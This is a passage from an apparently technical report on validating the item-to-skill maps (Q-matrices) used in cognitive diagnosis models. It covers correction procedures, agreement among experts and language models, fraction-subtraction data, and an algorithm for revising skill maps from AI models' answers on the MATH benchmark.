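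DeCarlo's approach can correct only the entries that the analyst already doubts, so errors elsewhere stay in the map. *Statistical analysis of Q-matrix based diagnostic classification models*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2015), instead estimates the whole map from the answers, with a penalty that favours simple maps. *Bayesian Estimation of the DINA Q matrix* (2018) builds on that work with an algorithm that estimates every entry and allows only maps that satisfy identifiability conditions. Estimating the whole map removes the dependence on a draft, but somebody still has to decide which skill each column represents.

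### How well the procedures recover a known map

In a simulation, the researcher invents a true map, generates answers from it, changes some entries at random, and checks whether a procedure can correct them. *Improving Robustness in Q-Matrix Validation Using an Iterative and Dynamic Procedure* (Nájera, Sorrel and colleagues, 2020) used 30 items, five skills and 1,000 test-takers. Of the 150 entries in each map, 10% to 40% were wrong at the start. Each condition had 200 datasets.

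Their own procedure uses the discrimination index but changes only one item at a time. After each change, the analyst refits the model and recalculates the cutoff from the 2019 formula. The analyst always changes the item whose draft and suggested rows differ most in the variance they explain. The table gives the median percentage of correct entries.

| Correct entries at the start | One pass, formula cutoff | Repeated, formula cutoff | One pass, cutoff 0.95 | Repeated, cutoff 0.95 |
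| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 93.3% | 82.7% | 78.0% |
| 70% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 72.0% | 68.7% |
| 60% | 74.0% | 89.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% |

With the formula cutoff, repeating the procedure makes a large difference when the draft map is bad. With a cutoff of 0.95, the same procedure made a 90% correct map worse, and repeating it made the map worse still, because it kept adding unneeded skills. The procedure finishes and produces a map in either case, so an analyst with real data would have no direct way of knowing which column of the table applied.

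The simulations of the Hull method covered much more ground: 144 conditions with 500 datasets each, four or eight skills, 16 to 64 items, and 0%, 15% or 30% wrong entries. Nájera and colleagues counted separately how many correct entries each procedure left alone and how many wrong ones it fixed. Across all conditions, the Hull method kept 96.5% of correct entries and fixed 80.0% of wrong ones, and the stepwise method kept 95.5% and fixed 76.6%. The Hull results varied a good deal by condition (medians again):

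| Condition | Correct entries kept | Wrong entries fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item quality 0.4 | 95.3% | 42.9% |
| Item quality 0.6 | 96.7% | 84.2% |
| Item quality 0.8 | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| 500 test-takers | 95.4% | 78.9% |
| 1,000 test-takers | 97.5% | 81.1% |
| Four items per skill in the map | 96.8% | 65.8% |
| Eight items per skill in the map | 96.3% | 90.9% |
| All skill combinations equally common | 97.1% | 84.2% |
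| Skills related through one general ability | 96.0% | 76.3% |
| 15% of entries wrong at the start | 96.3% | 81.6% |
| 30% of entries wrong at the start | 95.5% | 77.9% |

Item quality has the largest effect on these results, and doubling the number of test-takers changes them little. Even a low rate of spoiling correct entries, which Nájera and colleagues find reassuring, can do net harm, because a good draft map has far more correct entries than wrong ones. For example, if a map has 100 entries, five of them wrong, and the items have quality 0.4, the rates in the table imply that the method would fix about two errors and introduce four or five. With 15 wrong entries, it would fix about six and introduce four. These figures are rough because the rates are medians over many conditions, but they suggest that someone with a careful map and noisy items might do better to leave the map unchanged.

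The discrimination index with the formula cutoff performed about as well as the other procedures with four skills but much worse with eight. With eight, it got only 32.8% of entries right and added an average of 252 unneeded entries to maps of 256 or 512 entries. The formula came from simulations with five skills and set the cutoff too high for eight. According to a review that the same paper cites, eight is the average number of skills in applied studies.

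The stepwise method beat the Hull method mainly under the worst conditions, with poor items, eight skills, a short test, only 500 test-takers and a draft that contained errors.

Mapping errors are harder to find and correct when people learn the skills in a fixed order than when the skills are only related. *Evaluation of Q-Matrix Validation Methods Under Attribute Hierarchies*, a conference paper from April 2026, compared four procedures on four kinds of order. The Hull method was best at excluding unneeded skills. The discrimination index and the stepwise method were better at including required skills but could add unneeded ones. The logistic-regression method best balanced the two goals. An analyst therefore has to decide whether adding unneeded skills or omitting required ones would be worse before choosing a procedure.

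Other recent simulations cover pupils who take a test more than once. *NLP-Informed Dynamic Cognitive Diagnosis Modelling* (2026) compares a Bayesian model that uses the wording of the items to set its prior for the map of items to skills with a baseline model that does not. Both recovered the map almost perfectly in most conditions, so using the wording could improve recovery only a little. Recovery improved with more pupils and more items.

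*Interpreting Learning Under Competing Models* (2026) compared two ways of analysing a test given on two occasions. A joint model, which estimated the item-skill maps for both occasions along with the pupils' learning, got nearly every map entry right. A stepwise approach, which first analysed each occasion separately, got 92% to 100% of entries right for the first occasion but only 59% to 84% for the second.

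### What uncorrected errors do to test-takers

Rupp and Templin changed only one entry in each row of their map. The simulations of repeated correction show how the damage grows with the number of errors. Nájera and colleagues recorded how often the model got all five of a test-taker's skills right:

| Wrong entries at the start | Uncorrected map | After repeated correction | True map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
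| 10% | 58.3% | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| 20% | 48.4% | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| 30% | 32.5% | 61.3% | 64.3% |
| 40% | 22.7% | 57.9% | 63.9% |

Even with the true map, 30 items of medium quality are too few to classify every skill correctly for more than about 64% of people. The true map gives 91% correct classifications when each skill is counted separately, and an uncorrected map with 40% wrong entries gives 76%. So a map with many errors can still look fairly accurate if the analyst reports accuracy per skill.

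Noisy items can reduce accuracy more than errors in the map do. Nájera and colleagues found that, after the map was corrected with the Hull method, the model identified the full list of skills correctly for 91% of test-takers when items were high quality, 61% when they were medium quality and 21% when they were poor.

The kind of mapping error, as well as the number, affects how many people are classified correctly. In the simulations that started with 30% wrong entries, one pass with the formula cutoff produced a map with 81.7% correct entries, which lacked 17 required skills and listed 11 unneeded ones. Repeated correction with the 0.95 cutoff produced a map with only 68.7% correct entries, which lacked only one required skill but listed 46 unneeded ones. The second map classified 53.1% of people correctly, compared with 45.7% for the first.

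According to Nájera and colleagues, this happens because a general model estimates a separate effect for an unneeded skill, and with enough data that effect comes out close to zero. But the model cannot compensate for a required skill that is missing from the row. The argument is weaker for DINA, which gives an unneeded skill no separate effect that could shrink.

### Correcting a map with estimates that depend on it

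To calculate the discrimination index, the analyst needs to know how common each combination of skills is and how often each group passes the item. The analyst estimates both by fitting a model with the draft map, and the gap and mismatch methods also depend on that map. De la Torre and Chiu accepted that draft maps will always contain errors, at least for long tests, but argued that a few errors do little harm. If most rows are right, the answers to the items in those rows are enough to work out who has which skills, and the wrong rows can then be identified.

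This works less well when errors point in the same direction. Suppose a benchmark lists six items under "applies a formula", but five of them also require reading a graph. All four combinations of the two skills are equally common, and pass rates are 80% and 20% as before. If the map has only the formula column, the fitted model will roughly separate people with both skills from everyone else, because five of the six items require both. The analyst will then call the people with both skills "those who know the formula", and the five mislabelled items will look fine, with guess rates of about 0.2. The sixth item requires only the formula, so people who know the formula but can't read graphs pass it 80% of the time. Because the analyst counts these people as not knowing the formula, the item's guess rate appears to be 0.4, and the only correctly labelled item looks faulty.

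Repeated correction can make a mapping better or worse. Nájera and colleagues warn of a "snowball" effect, in which each wrong change distorts the estimates used for the next one, so their procedure changes the most suspicious row first and refits the model before changing another.

In their reply to Liu, de la Torre and Chiu conceded that the procedure's estimates may also stop changing while the map is still wrong. Liu conjectured that a draft map close enough to the true one would prevent this. De la Torre and Chiu answered that no systematic research had shown that a draft row close to the true one is easier to correct than a distant one. For instance, if an item requires three skills, nobody had shown that a draft row with one skill too many is easier to correct than one with two too few.

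One way to avoid relying on the draft is to test the model as a whole before changing anything. *Detection of Cognitive Diagnostic Model Misspecification using New Lancaster-Chesher Information Matrix Tests* (2026) derives tests of this kind. The paper checks how often they raise a false alarm on 500 artificial datasets of 134 pupils each, generated from a model fitted to a well-known set of answers to fraction problems. An alarm means that something in the model is wrong, but the analyst still has to find out whether it is the map or the assumed way in which skills combine.

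### What simulations leave out

The recovery rates above come from conditions that favour the procedures. Both studies by Nájera and colleagues simulated answers with the same general model they later fitted, so the data included no shortcuts, alternative ways of solving an item, or items whose answers depended on each other. When they introduced errors into the mapping, they also left one correct single-skill item unchanged for every skill. Those items anchor each skill's column in the mapping, and a benchmark made up of long tasks may have no such items.

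The simulated errors were also random, but experts who misunderstand a skill will probably make the same mistake on every item that involves it. Chen's results suggest that this difference matters, since recovery mostly succeeded when the uncertain entries were scattered but failed when they covered a whole column and other entries were wrong.

Simulations also give the analyst the right number of skills. Nájera and colleagues call the need to know this number an unsolved limitation of methods for both correcting and estimating maps. None of the correction procedures described here can add a column, so if the map omits a skill, such as familiarity with the answer format, the procedure will spread that skill's effects over the existing columns. A procedure can also swap two columns. In a simulation, researchers can reorder them by comparing them with the true map, as Nájera and colleagues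 did before scoring. With real data, experts have to notice the swap themselves, for example by seeing that the column labelled "algebra" now describes geometry.

Nobody knows the true map for real answers, so "recovery" can only mean agreement with a map that experts accept. Kalkan and Toprak's simulations had favoured Chiu's method, but on real data they found that both methods recovered entries only at the base rate.

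The best-known real dataset contains 536 pupils' answers to fraction-subtraction problems. Nájera and colleagues applied repeated correction to 11 of the items, which experts had mapped to four skills. The procedure deleted six entries from the experts' map and added none. Five of the six were for simplifying fractions, a skill the map almost always listed together with two others. Nájera and colleagues think the experts were probably right to include it, but the procedure could not distinguish it from the other two skills using the pupils' answers.

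The sixth deletion is stranger, because the procedure removed basic fraction subtraction from the skills required for 3½ − 2³⁄₂. Both numbers equal 3½, so perhaps nearly every pupil could do the subtraction once they had rewritten them. If so, the skill was necessary but explained almost no variance, because almost no pupil who got that far lacked it. All these procedures look for skills that distinguish the test-takers in the sample, which are not necessarily all the skills the item requires.

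Nájera and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the final decision to experts. A panel would draw up the map and record how sure it is of each entry, the analyst would run a correction procedure, and the panel would meet again to decide which changes make sense. If all the experts agreed on an entry, they would probably keep it even when the procedure would change it. This advice is sensible as long as experts who agree with each other are usually right.

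## How often experts map items to the wrong skills

Nobody knows how often experts map items to the wrong skills, because measuring that would require a map already known to be correct. Researchers have published three other figures that are easy to mistake for an error rate. The first is how often experts disagree when given the same items. The second is how many entries differ between a map and a revised version of it. The third is how well a model fitted with the map accounts for test-takers' answers.

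How often experts disagree gives a minimum for their average error rate. Each entry is either 1 or 0, so when two experts disagree about an entry, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of entries, their error rates average at least 10%. The average could be higher, because both experts can make the same mistake. The minimum assumes that each entry has one right answer, which may not be true if test-takers solve the item in different ways.

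A revised map may also be wrong, since revision can make a good draft worse. Checking how well a map fits test-takers' answers doesn't settle whether it is correct, because a poor fit may have causes other than an error in the map, and a different map might fit equally well.

### Experts compared with one another

Language testers have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone can tell what a reading question tests. Alderson and Lukmani (1989), in *Cognition and reading*, asked nine university teachers to sort 41 questions from a second-language reading test by whether they tested lower, middle or higher-order abilities. The teachers agreed very little on 27 of the questions. Their descriptions, in their own words, of what each question tested also often varied considerably. The questions they agreed on had little in common in either difficulty or level.

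In 1993, by contrast, Tom Lumley reported that five raters agreed closely when they matched subskills to the questions in an English test for students from non-English-speaking backgrounds. *Validation of sub-constructs in reading comprehension tests using teachers’ classification*, which recounts both studies, notes that the raters in such studies were few, well trained and usually test writers. Training can produce agreement by giving everyone the same definitions, even if those definitions don't describe what readers do.

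The same paper reports a study of eleven Swedish teachers with less training of this kind, who sorted 19 questions from the national reading test for 15- and 16-year-olds into four categories of reading process. They had given and marked the test every year of their careers, and most had seen these questions before, but their classifications still had limited reliability. The classification matters because pupils must score points in at least three of the four categories to pass. The study excluded a twelfth teacher who kept putting questions into several categories, against the instructions. A skill map would have allowed this, and it may have been more accurate.

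Percentages of agreement can mislead when most entries are 0, as they are in most skill maps. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. McCray (2013), in *Assessing inter-rater agreement for nominal judgement variables*, gives an example in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. If each says "yes" to half of the items, kappa is 0.80. If each says "yes" to 85, kappa is only 0.61, because they would agree on about three quarters of the items by chance. McCray also collected experts' judgements on eight yes-or-no features of 82 reading items. Overall, the experts agreed 82% of the time, but kappa was 0.34. On whether an item required outside information, they agreed 86% of the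 time, but kappa was 0.06. Two studies can therefore be compared only if they use the same measure and have a similar share of "yes" judgements.

*Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* (2026) describes a more recent panel of seven specialists who trained together on the definitions of eight reading skills. Each then mapped the items of a 20-item English test for Chinese university students to those skills. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.569. That is moderate on one common scale, but Krippendorff, who sets a stricter standard, advises disregarding anything below 0.67.

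The seven experts' answers on item 6 show where their disagreement came from. Four listed inferring a cause, four listed understanding a sentence's literal meaning, one listed inferring a word's meaning, and one listed inferring the theme. After a discussion, all seven agreed on only the first two skills. Compared with that final answer, 8 of their 56 original entries were wrong, and 6 of those 8 were failures to list one of the two agreed skills.

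Discussion raised the kappa for the whole map to 0.833. The experts had heard one another's reasons but had no new evidence about how students answer the items, so the increase shows that they could persuade each other. Discussion is useful for finding careless mistakes but less useful for finding mistakes that everyone shares.

Arda and colleagues ran a similar check for AI benchmarks, using a language model's mapping of 9,523 items to skills. They first merged the model's 13,276 skill descriptions into 100 skills, which left about 1.5 skills per item. Three annotators with master's degrees in engineering then judged 780 pairs of an item and an assigned skill, deciding whether answering the item required the skill. The majority accepted 652 pairs, or 83.6%. Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, averaged 0.715.

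These annotators saw only item-skill pairs that were already in the map, so they could find unneeded skills but not missing ones. The map has about 14,000 entries of 1 and 938,000 entries of 0, and the annotators checked none of the zeros. If 1% of the zeros were wrong, the map would lack about 9,400 required skills, far more than the 2,300 or so unneeded ones implied by the annotators' rejection rate. The 2,300 is a rough estimate because Arda and colleagues sampled up to ten items for each skill, however common the skill was.

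The annotators also had an easier job than the reading experts, who started with an empty row for each question and had to identify the skills themselves. Someone who sees a question next to the name of a related skill can accept the pair without working out what else the question needs.

### Experts and language models compared with an accepted map

In 2013 Li and Suen published a map linking the 20 multiple-choice questions in a four-passage reading test to five skills: vocabulary, syntax, extracting explicit information, connecting and synthesising, and making inferences. Four advanced doctoral students with long experience of teaching English took a training session, then mapped the items separately and wrote down their evidence. Li and Suen drew on expert judgement and on students who thought aloud while answering, then checked the map against response data.

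In *The Use of AI Tools to Develop and Validate Q-Matrices*, Fan, Bialo and Li (2026) compared the four experts' maps with this validated one. They also gave several language models the experts' training materials and asked each for a map, first in May 2025 and again with newer versions in January 2026. The table shows each model's agreement (kappa) with the validated map.

| Model, May 2025 | Kappa | Model, January 2026 | Kappa |
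| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.33 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.21 |
| ChatGPT 4.5 | 0.24 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.12 | | |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than all four experts, and every model from January 2026 did worse than all four, so the experts' kappas must lie between 0.42 and 0.63. The validated map has 34 ones among its 100 entries. If each expert's map had about as many, each expert differed from the validated map on roughly 17 to 26 entries. The comparison probably overstates the experts' accuracy, because expert judgement went into the validated map.

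All these models are out of date now, but a lack of general ability may not have been the main problem, since the newer versions did worse than the older ones. Part of the drop could be chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. But ChatGPT 5.2 also differed systematically from the experts. It didn't list vocabulary or syntax for any item, explaining that "no item hinges on decoding infrequent words or complex sentence structures". The validated map lists at least one of the two for 13 of the 20 items.

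Fan and colleagues suggest that the model reinterpreted the coding rules. But its answer is not absurd, because whether an item requires vocabulary depends on who is taking the test. A learner of English may get a question wrong because of one unfamiliar word in a passage that a fluent reader would find ordinary.

ChatGPT 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 produced nearly identical maps (kappa = 0.97), but neither agreed well with the validated map. If the validated map is roughly right, the two models made nearly all the same mistakes. An evaluator who asks several language models for a map and keeps the entries they agree on could therefore keep their shared mistakes.

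Language models appear to do better with arithmetic. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aşiret and Sünbül in which ChatGPT 4o's map of 12 fraction problems overlapped strongly with maps made by researchers and other experts. The steps of a subtraction are easier to name than the processes involved in reading. But researchers have been publishing maps of these problems for decades, so the model's training data may have included one.

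In *A Framework for Human-AI Q-Matrix Refinement*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a 26-item thermodynamics test. The test's designers had mapped each item to the misconceptions it could reveal, from a list of 34 that included the belief that metals are naturally colder than other materials. Mapping items to misconceptions is much the same task as mapping them to skills.

The experts' map has 76 ones among 884 entries. Counting only high-confidence labels, a map produced by OpenAI's GPT-5 included 41 of those 76 ones and added 52 others. It agreed with the experts' map on 90% of entries, but a map containing only zeros would agree on 91%. When less confident labels are also counted, GPT-5's map included 61 of the 76 ones and added 188 others.

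Zhang and colleagues warn against treating all the additions as mistakes, since the experts can forget what confuses a beginner and may have overlooked some misconceptions.

A language model can also use response data to revise its own map. In *Leveraging LLM Tool Calling for Automating Q-Matrix Construction in Cognitive Diagnosis Analysis*, a conference paper from April 2026, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each mapped a 13-item social anxiety questionnaire to three attributes. Each was then given estimates from a cognitive diagnosis model fitted with its map, and used them to propose changes to the map. This brought Claude's map slightly closer to the accepted one. The method as a whole did about as well as a correction procedure based on the discrimination index.

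### Maps compared with test-takers' answers

Seven reading specialists mapped the items to skills, but their map did not fit the answers of 1,083 students. A general model did not reproduce the relations between pairs of items when it used either the specialists' map or one based on 16 students' written reports of how they had answered. A map by DeepSeek-V3.2 fit better, and a version of it revised by two of the seven specialists fit best.

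This is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems. The test is based on the worst-fitting pair of items, and with the experts' map only one pair out of 190, items 11 and 12, fitted badly. Two questions about the same passage could fit badly even if their rows in the map were right, because a student who misread the passage would probably miss both.

Other maps came first on other measures of fit. A map by the language model Doubao 2.0 fit best by the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure, while the experts' map fit best by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises complicated models more heavily. Under two simpler models of how skills combine, none of the six maps passed the test of item pairs.

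The researchers also estimated how often each map would classify students correctly on all eight skills. The estimates ranged from 57% for the experts' map to 71% for the revised DeepSeek map. But each estimate comes from a model fitted on the assumption that its own map is correct, so it measures how certain the classifications are under that assumption. The researchers couldn't check the classifications themselves because there was no independent record of which students had which skills.

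DeepSeek's map also had faults. The researchers found at least one unneeded skill in five of its 20 rows, including one row with six skills. Removing the unneeded skills improved the fit to item pairs. The two specialists who did the revision had helped to make the original expert map, so they had approved two different maps of the same test. Their judgments apparently depended in part on which draft they were reviewing.

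On the thermodynamics test, language models' maps also fitted the students' answers better than the experts' map did. Zhang and colleagues fitted a neural-network model to the answers of about 614 students with each map and measured how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.717 with the experts' map, 0.780 with the best GPT-5 map, and 0.752 with a map by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

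The best maps were made with some help from human experts. Five physics education researchers had annotated five of the items, and the language models received their reasoning as examples. Better prediction also doesn't prove that a map is correct, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a column can improve predictions even if its label is wrong.

### Twenty fraction problems and two rival maps

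Nájera and colleagues' 11 fraction-subtraction problems come from a set of 20 that experts mapped to eight skills. In *Estimating the Cognitive Diagnosis Q Matrix with Expert Knowledge*, Culpepper (2019) asked which of those skills the 536 pupils' answers support.

Culpepper used Bayesian estimation to infer a new map of items to skills from the answers, while also estimating whether each skill's column in the experts' map helped predict a column in the new one. Each expert skill could match at most one recovered skill. Culpepper counted a match as supported if its estimated probability was above 0.5, and excluded the skill "subtracting numerators" because the experts had listed it for all but one item.

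| Expert skill | Items that require it | Items that require only it | Highest support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convert a whole number to a fraction | 3 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Separate a whole number from a fraction | 13 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Simplify before subtracting | 3 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Find a common denominator | 5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Borrow from the whole number | 8 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Borrow between columns when subtracting numerators | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |
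| Subtract numerators | 19 | 2 | not tested |
| Reduce the answer to its simplest form | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |

The answers supported two of the seven skills that Culpepper tested. A third, borrowing from the whole number, came fairly close, and the other four had almost no support.

Even if every entry in the table were right, the pupils' answers could not establish the whole map, because only two skills have single-skill items and column borrowing appears in two items instead of the three it needs.

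The experts seem to have overlooked column borrowing in item 10, which is 4⁴⁄₁₂ − 2⁷⁄₁₂. A pupil who borrows from the 4 gets 3¹⁶⁄₁₂ and must then subtract 7 from 16, which needs column borrowing. The experts listed that skill for item 18, 4¹⁄₁₀ − 2⁸⁄₁₀, where the same step leaves 11 − 8, but not for item 10. Adding it would raise the number of items listed for column borrowing from two to three.

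Item 3, ⁵⁄₆ − ¹⁄₉, has no single right entry for borrowing, because the need to borrow depends on which common denominator the pupil uses. A pupil who uses 18 subtracts 2 from 15 and doesn't need to borrow. A pupil who multiplies the two denominators gets 54 and has to borrow to subtract 6 from 45. The experts entered 0, meaning borrowing isn't required, which is correct for pupils who look for the lowest common denominator.

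Culpepper's recovered map has seven skills. The table lists the items for which each skill's estimated probability of being required was above 0.5.

| Recovered skill | Items | Closest expert skill or possible meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7, 15, 18, 19 | Convert a whole number to a fraction |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 13 | Find a common denominator |
| 3 | 4, 8, 10 to 20 | Some overlap with borrowing from the whole number |
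| 4 | 5, 9 | None offered |
| 5 | 6, 12 | Solve by subtracting numerators alone |
| 6 | 4, 8 | Recognise equivalent fractions |
| 7 | 6, 12, 14, 16 | Subtract without converting anything |

The last four skills match none of the experts' skills, though Culpepper suggests meanings for three of them. The most persuasive suggestion is that the sixth skill is noticing that the two numbers are equal. Item 8 is ⅔ − ⅔ and item 4 is 3½ − 2³⁄₂, so a pupil who notices this can answer zero without working anything out. The experts had mapped item 4 to four skills, but such a pupil needs none of them.

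Even the supported skills are not perfect matches. Culpepper describes the first, converting whole numbers, as recovered exactly, but item 18 has a probability of 0.67 for it and contains no whole number to convert. The second, finding a common denominator, includes item 6, ⁶⁄₇ − ⁴⁄₇, with a probability that rounds to 1.00. Those fractions already have a common denominator, so this column can't measure only the ability to find one.

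The third recovered skill covers every item from 10 to 20. Culpepper cites an earlier analysis with the DINA model that found a similar column. Ten of the eleven items involve a whole or mixed number, which may explain the grouping. But if the numbering follows the order of the test, the column could also reflect pupils who ran out of time or lost interest, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

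There are also reasons to doubt the rival map. Three of its skills appear in only two items each, so it fails the three-item condition more often than the experts' map does. The method was not limited to maps that the answers can identify. The number of skills is also uncertain, since a six-skill model fitted almost as well as the seven-skill one (8,678 against 8,676 on a measure where lower is better). The seven-skill model has 1,280 item parameters for 536 pupils, and it is workable only on the assumption that most of those parameters are close to zero.

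Culpepper also tested the method on simulated answers to 20 items that required three skills. With 500 test-takers, it picked out exactly the right expert columns in 58% of runs when the skills were unrelated and 41% when they were related. With 1,500 test-takers, those figures rose to 99% and 90%. The fraction data have about 500 pupils and more than three skills, so a lack of support for an expert skill is fairly weak evidence that the experts were wrong.

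Xu and Shang (2018) analysed the same pupils' answers but found support for three of the experts' skills: converting whole numbers, finding a common denominator and borrowing from the whole number. They left out items 6, 8 and 9, the only items the experts had mapped to a single skill. Neither analysis clearly supported skills such as reducing the answer to its simplest form, but these skills may still be necessary, like the subtraction step that Nájera and colleagues' procedure deleted.

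### Why these rates do not carry over to AI benchmarks

These studies suggest rates from one in seven to more than two in three, depending on whether the researchers counted single entries, items or whole skills. The rates are lowest for entries, partly because most entries are zeros that nobody would dispute. The correction procedure that Nájera and colleagues applied to 11 of the fraction problems changed 6 of 44 entries, or 14%, and Li and Suen's experts probably differed from the validated map on 17% to 26% of entries. Alderson and Lukmani's teachers showed very little agreement on 66% of items, and Culpepper found no clear support for five of the seven skills tested, or 71%.

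An evaluator cannot apply a number from this range to a benchmark, because benchmark labels contain a different kind of error. The experts in these studies tried to list every skill each item requires, while benchmark authors usually give the whole set one name. Suppose the fraction problems were a benchmark called "subtracting numerators". According to the experts' map, that label would be right for 19 of the 20 items, but it would leave out 37 of the 56 item-skill pairs the map marks as required, or about two thirds.

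Subject matter also affects how well experts agree. According to the Swedish study, Lombardi and colleagues found in 2010 that raters agreed more about the thinking required by mathematics items than about the thinking required by English items. The studies above cover reading, fractions, thermodynamics and social anxiety. None asked experts to map items that test whether a model refuses harmful requests or could help someone build a weapon, so agreement on those items might be higher or lower.

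The experts also mapped most of these items with pupils and language learners in mind, so their mappings may be wrong for an AI model. For example, a language model might recall the answer to a published fraction problem without doing any subtraction.

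## Response data from AI models on capability benchmarks

An evaluator who doubts that a map made for people applies to AI models can study the models' own answers. Liu and colleagues did this for MATH Level 5, a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems, using data on 4,491 models and 1,324 problems from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They removed every model and every problem with an average score below 5%, which left 2,765 models and 903 problems. The cutoff removed nearly a third of the problems because almost no model could solve them, so the study did not check the map for the hardest problems.

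### A map drafted from text and revised with answers

Liu and colleagues drafted the map without human annotators. An embedding model turned each problem and its solution into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The researchers compressed each list to 20 numbers and grouped problems with similar lists into 28 clusters of at least ten, with a penalty for mixing the benchmark's seven official topics. Gemini 3 Pro then described the skill that the problems in each cluster seemed to share, such as "Triangle Inequality" or "Recursive Properties". In the map, each problem got a 1 for its own cluster and a 0 for the other 27.

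The draft therefore gives every problem exactly one skill, chosen by subject and wording. To revise it, an algorithm repeats three updates many times:

- For each model and skill, it works out how likely the model is to have the skill, given the current map, and draws a yes or no with that probability.
- For each problem and skill, it does the same for the entry in the map, using the models' answers and a prior based on the draft.
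- For each problem, it recalculates how often models with all the required skills pass, and how often the others do.

The algorithm works on one entry at a time, so it does not have to sum over every possible combination of skills. With 28 skills, there are about 268 million combinations. The algorithm took less than seven minutes on a simulated test with 30 skills, 2,000 items and 3,000 models.

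The prior gives each entry of the draft a 90% chance of being right, which is weaker than it sounds. Each row has 27 zeros, so under the prior alone we would expect 2.7 of them to be wrong. When the algorithm tests whether to add a skill to a problem, the relevant models are those that have the skills already listed but lack the new one. At the study's average pass rates, each failure by such a model multiplies the odds that the new skill is required by 1.8, so four failures and no passes are enough to change the draft's entry.

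### How well the method recovers a known map

Liu and colleagues simulated 64 settings, each 100 times. They made the draft by replacing 10% of the true map's entries with coin flips, so about 5% of the draft's entries were wrong. The table shows some results for the noisier items, with slip and guess rates of 0.3.

| Skills | Items | Models | Prior trust in the draft | Rows entirely right | Skill profiles entirely right |
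| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 86.0% | 51.0% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 500 | 90% | 96.6% | 58.1% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 100.0% | 61.0% |
| 30 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 90% | 100.0% | 94.0% |

Adding models makes the map more accurate, and adding items does the same for the profiles. In the fourth row, which is closest in size to the real study, the algorithm recovered the whole map but got at least one of the 30 skills wrong for 39% of models.

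Like the simulations of correction procedures, these simulations used random errors and generated answers with the same model that the algorithm then fitted. Half of the simulated items required more than one skill, and the simulated draft usually listed those skills. The real draft never lists more than one skill per problem, so if many problems need two or three, its errors all leave out required skills.

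Gu and Xu proved in 2023 that the method is consistent when used without its prior. As the numbers of models and items grow, and the number of skills grows slowly enough, the shares of wrong rows and wrong profiles shrink towards zero, if the order of the columns is ignored. The theorem assumes that having the required skills raises the chance of passing by some margin, that no item requires more than a fixed number of skills, and that each skill has a fair share of items that require only that skill.

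The guarantee also assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the models. This is impossible with 28 skills, since 2,765 models can cover at most about 0.001% of the combinations. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the MATH data, and the revised map has to be judged by its contents. The map could still be right, since the simulations violated the same assumption (even 15 skills have 32,768 combinations) and the algorithm still recovered nearly every row.

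### Revised rows

One problem asks for the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The draft listed only "Range of Functions". The algorithm added "Solve Equations", and Liu and colleagues explain that the last step is to solve (x² − 16)² = 0. The addition is reasonable, but a model that can reach that step will rarely fail to solve x² = 16. If every such model has the skill, it can't explain differences in their answers, so the "Solve Equations" column may reflect something other than the ability to solve equations.

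In another problem, x² + ax + b = 0 and ax² + bx + 1 = 0 share a root, where a and b are real, and the task is to find all possible values of a + b. The draft put it under "Complex Numbers and Roots". The algorithm removed that skill and assigned "Solve Equations" and "Range of Functions". Liu and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the solution needs no explicit calculation with complex numbers. But the problem has two answers, −1 and 2, and the second comes from the case where the shared root is not a real number. A model that considered only real roots would miss that answer and fail. The deleted skill therefore looks necessary, and "Range of Functions" seems unrelated to the problem.

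Other revisions are better. For example, the draft had labeled a problem about the areas of concentric circles "Triangle Inequality", and the algorithm added "Circles and Angles". The algorithm also left many sensible rows unchanged.

Nobody checked the revised rows independently. Liu and colleagues chose 45 of the 903 problems, covering all 28 skills, and interpreted the changes themselves. Even so, they call some of the added skills "noise" on at least five of the 45. One of these, a problem about determinants, asks when three linear equations have a non-trivial solution. Its revised row lists seven skills, including "Game Theory with Integers" and "Word Problem with Percentage". Under DINA, that row implies that a model weak at percentages will do poorly on this problem.

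Some of the favourable interpretations are also generous. The algorithm added "Circles and Angles" to a problem about applying a zigzag function 2,005 times, and the appendix justifies this by citing a deep link between such functions and rotations. With 28 broad skills to choose from, an inventive reader can find a reason to match almost any problem with almost any skill. A fairer test would mix the revised rows with randomly altered ones and ask mathematicians to judge them without knowing which were which.

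Many of the additions may reflect differences in the models' general strength. "Solve Equations" appears as a new skill on at least a dozen of the 45 problems, including one about rolling three dice and one about counting palindromes. If the models without this skill are mostly the weaker ones, adding it to a hard problem will improve the fit whatever the problem is about. The "Solve Equations" column would then partly measure general strength.

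### What the profile adds to a plain score

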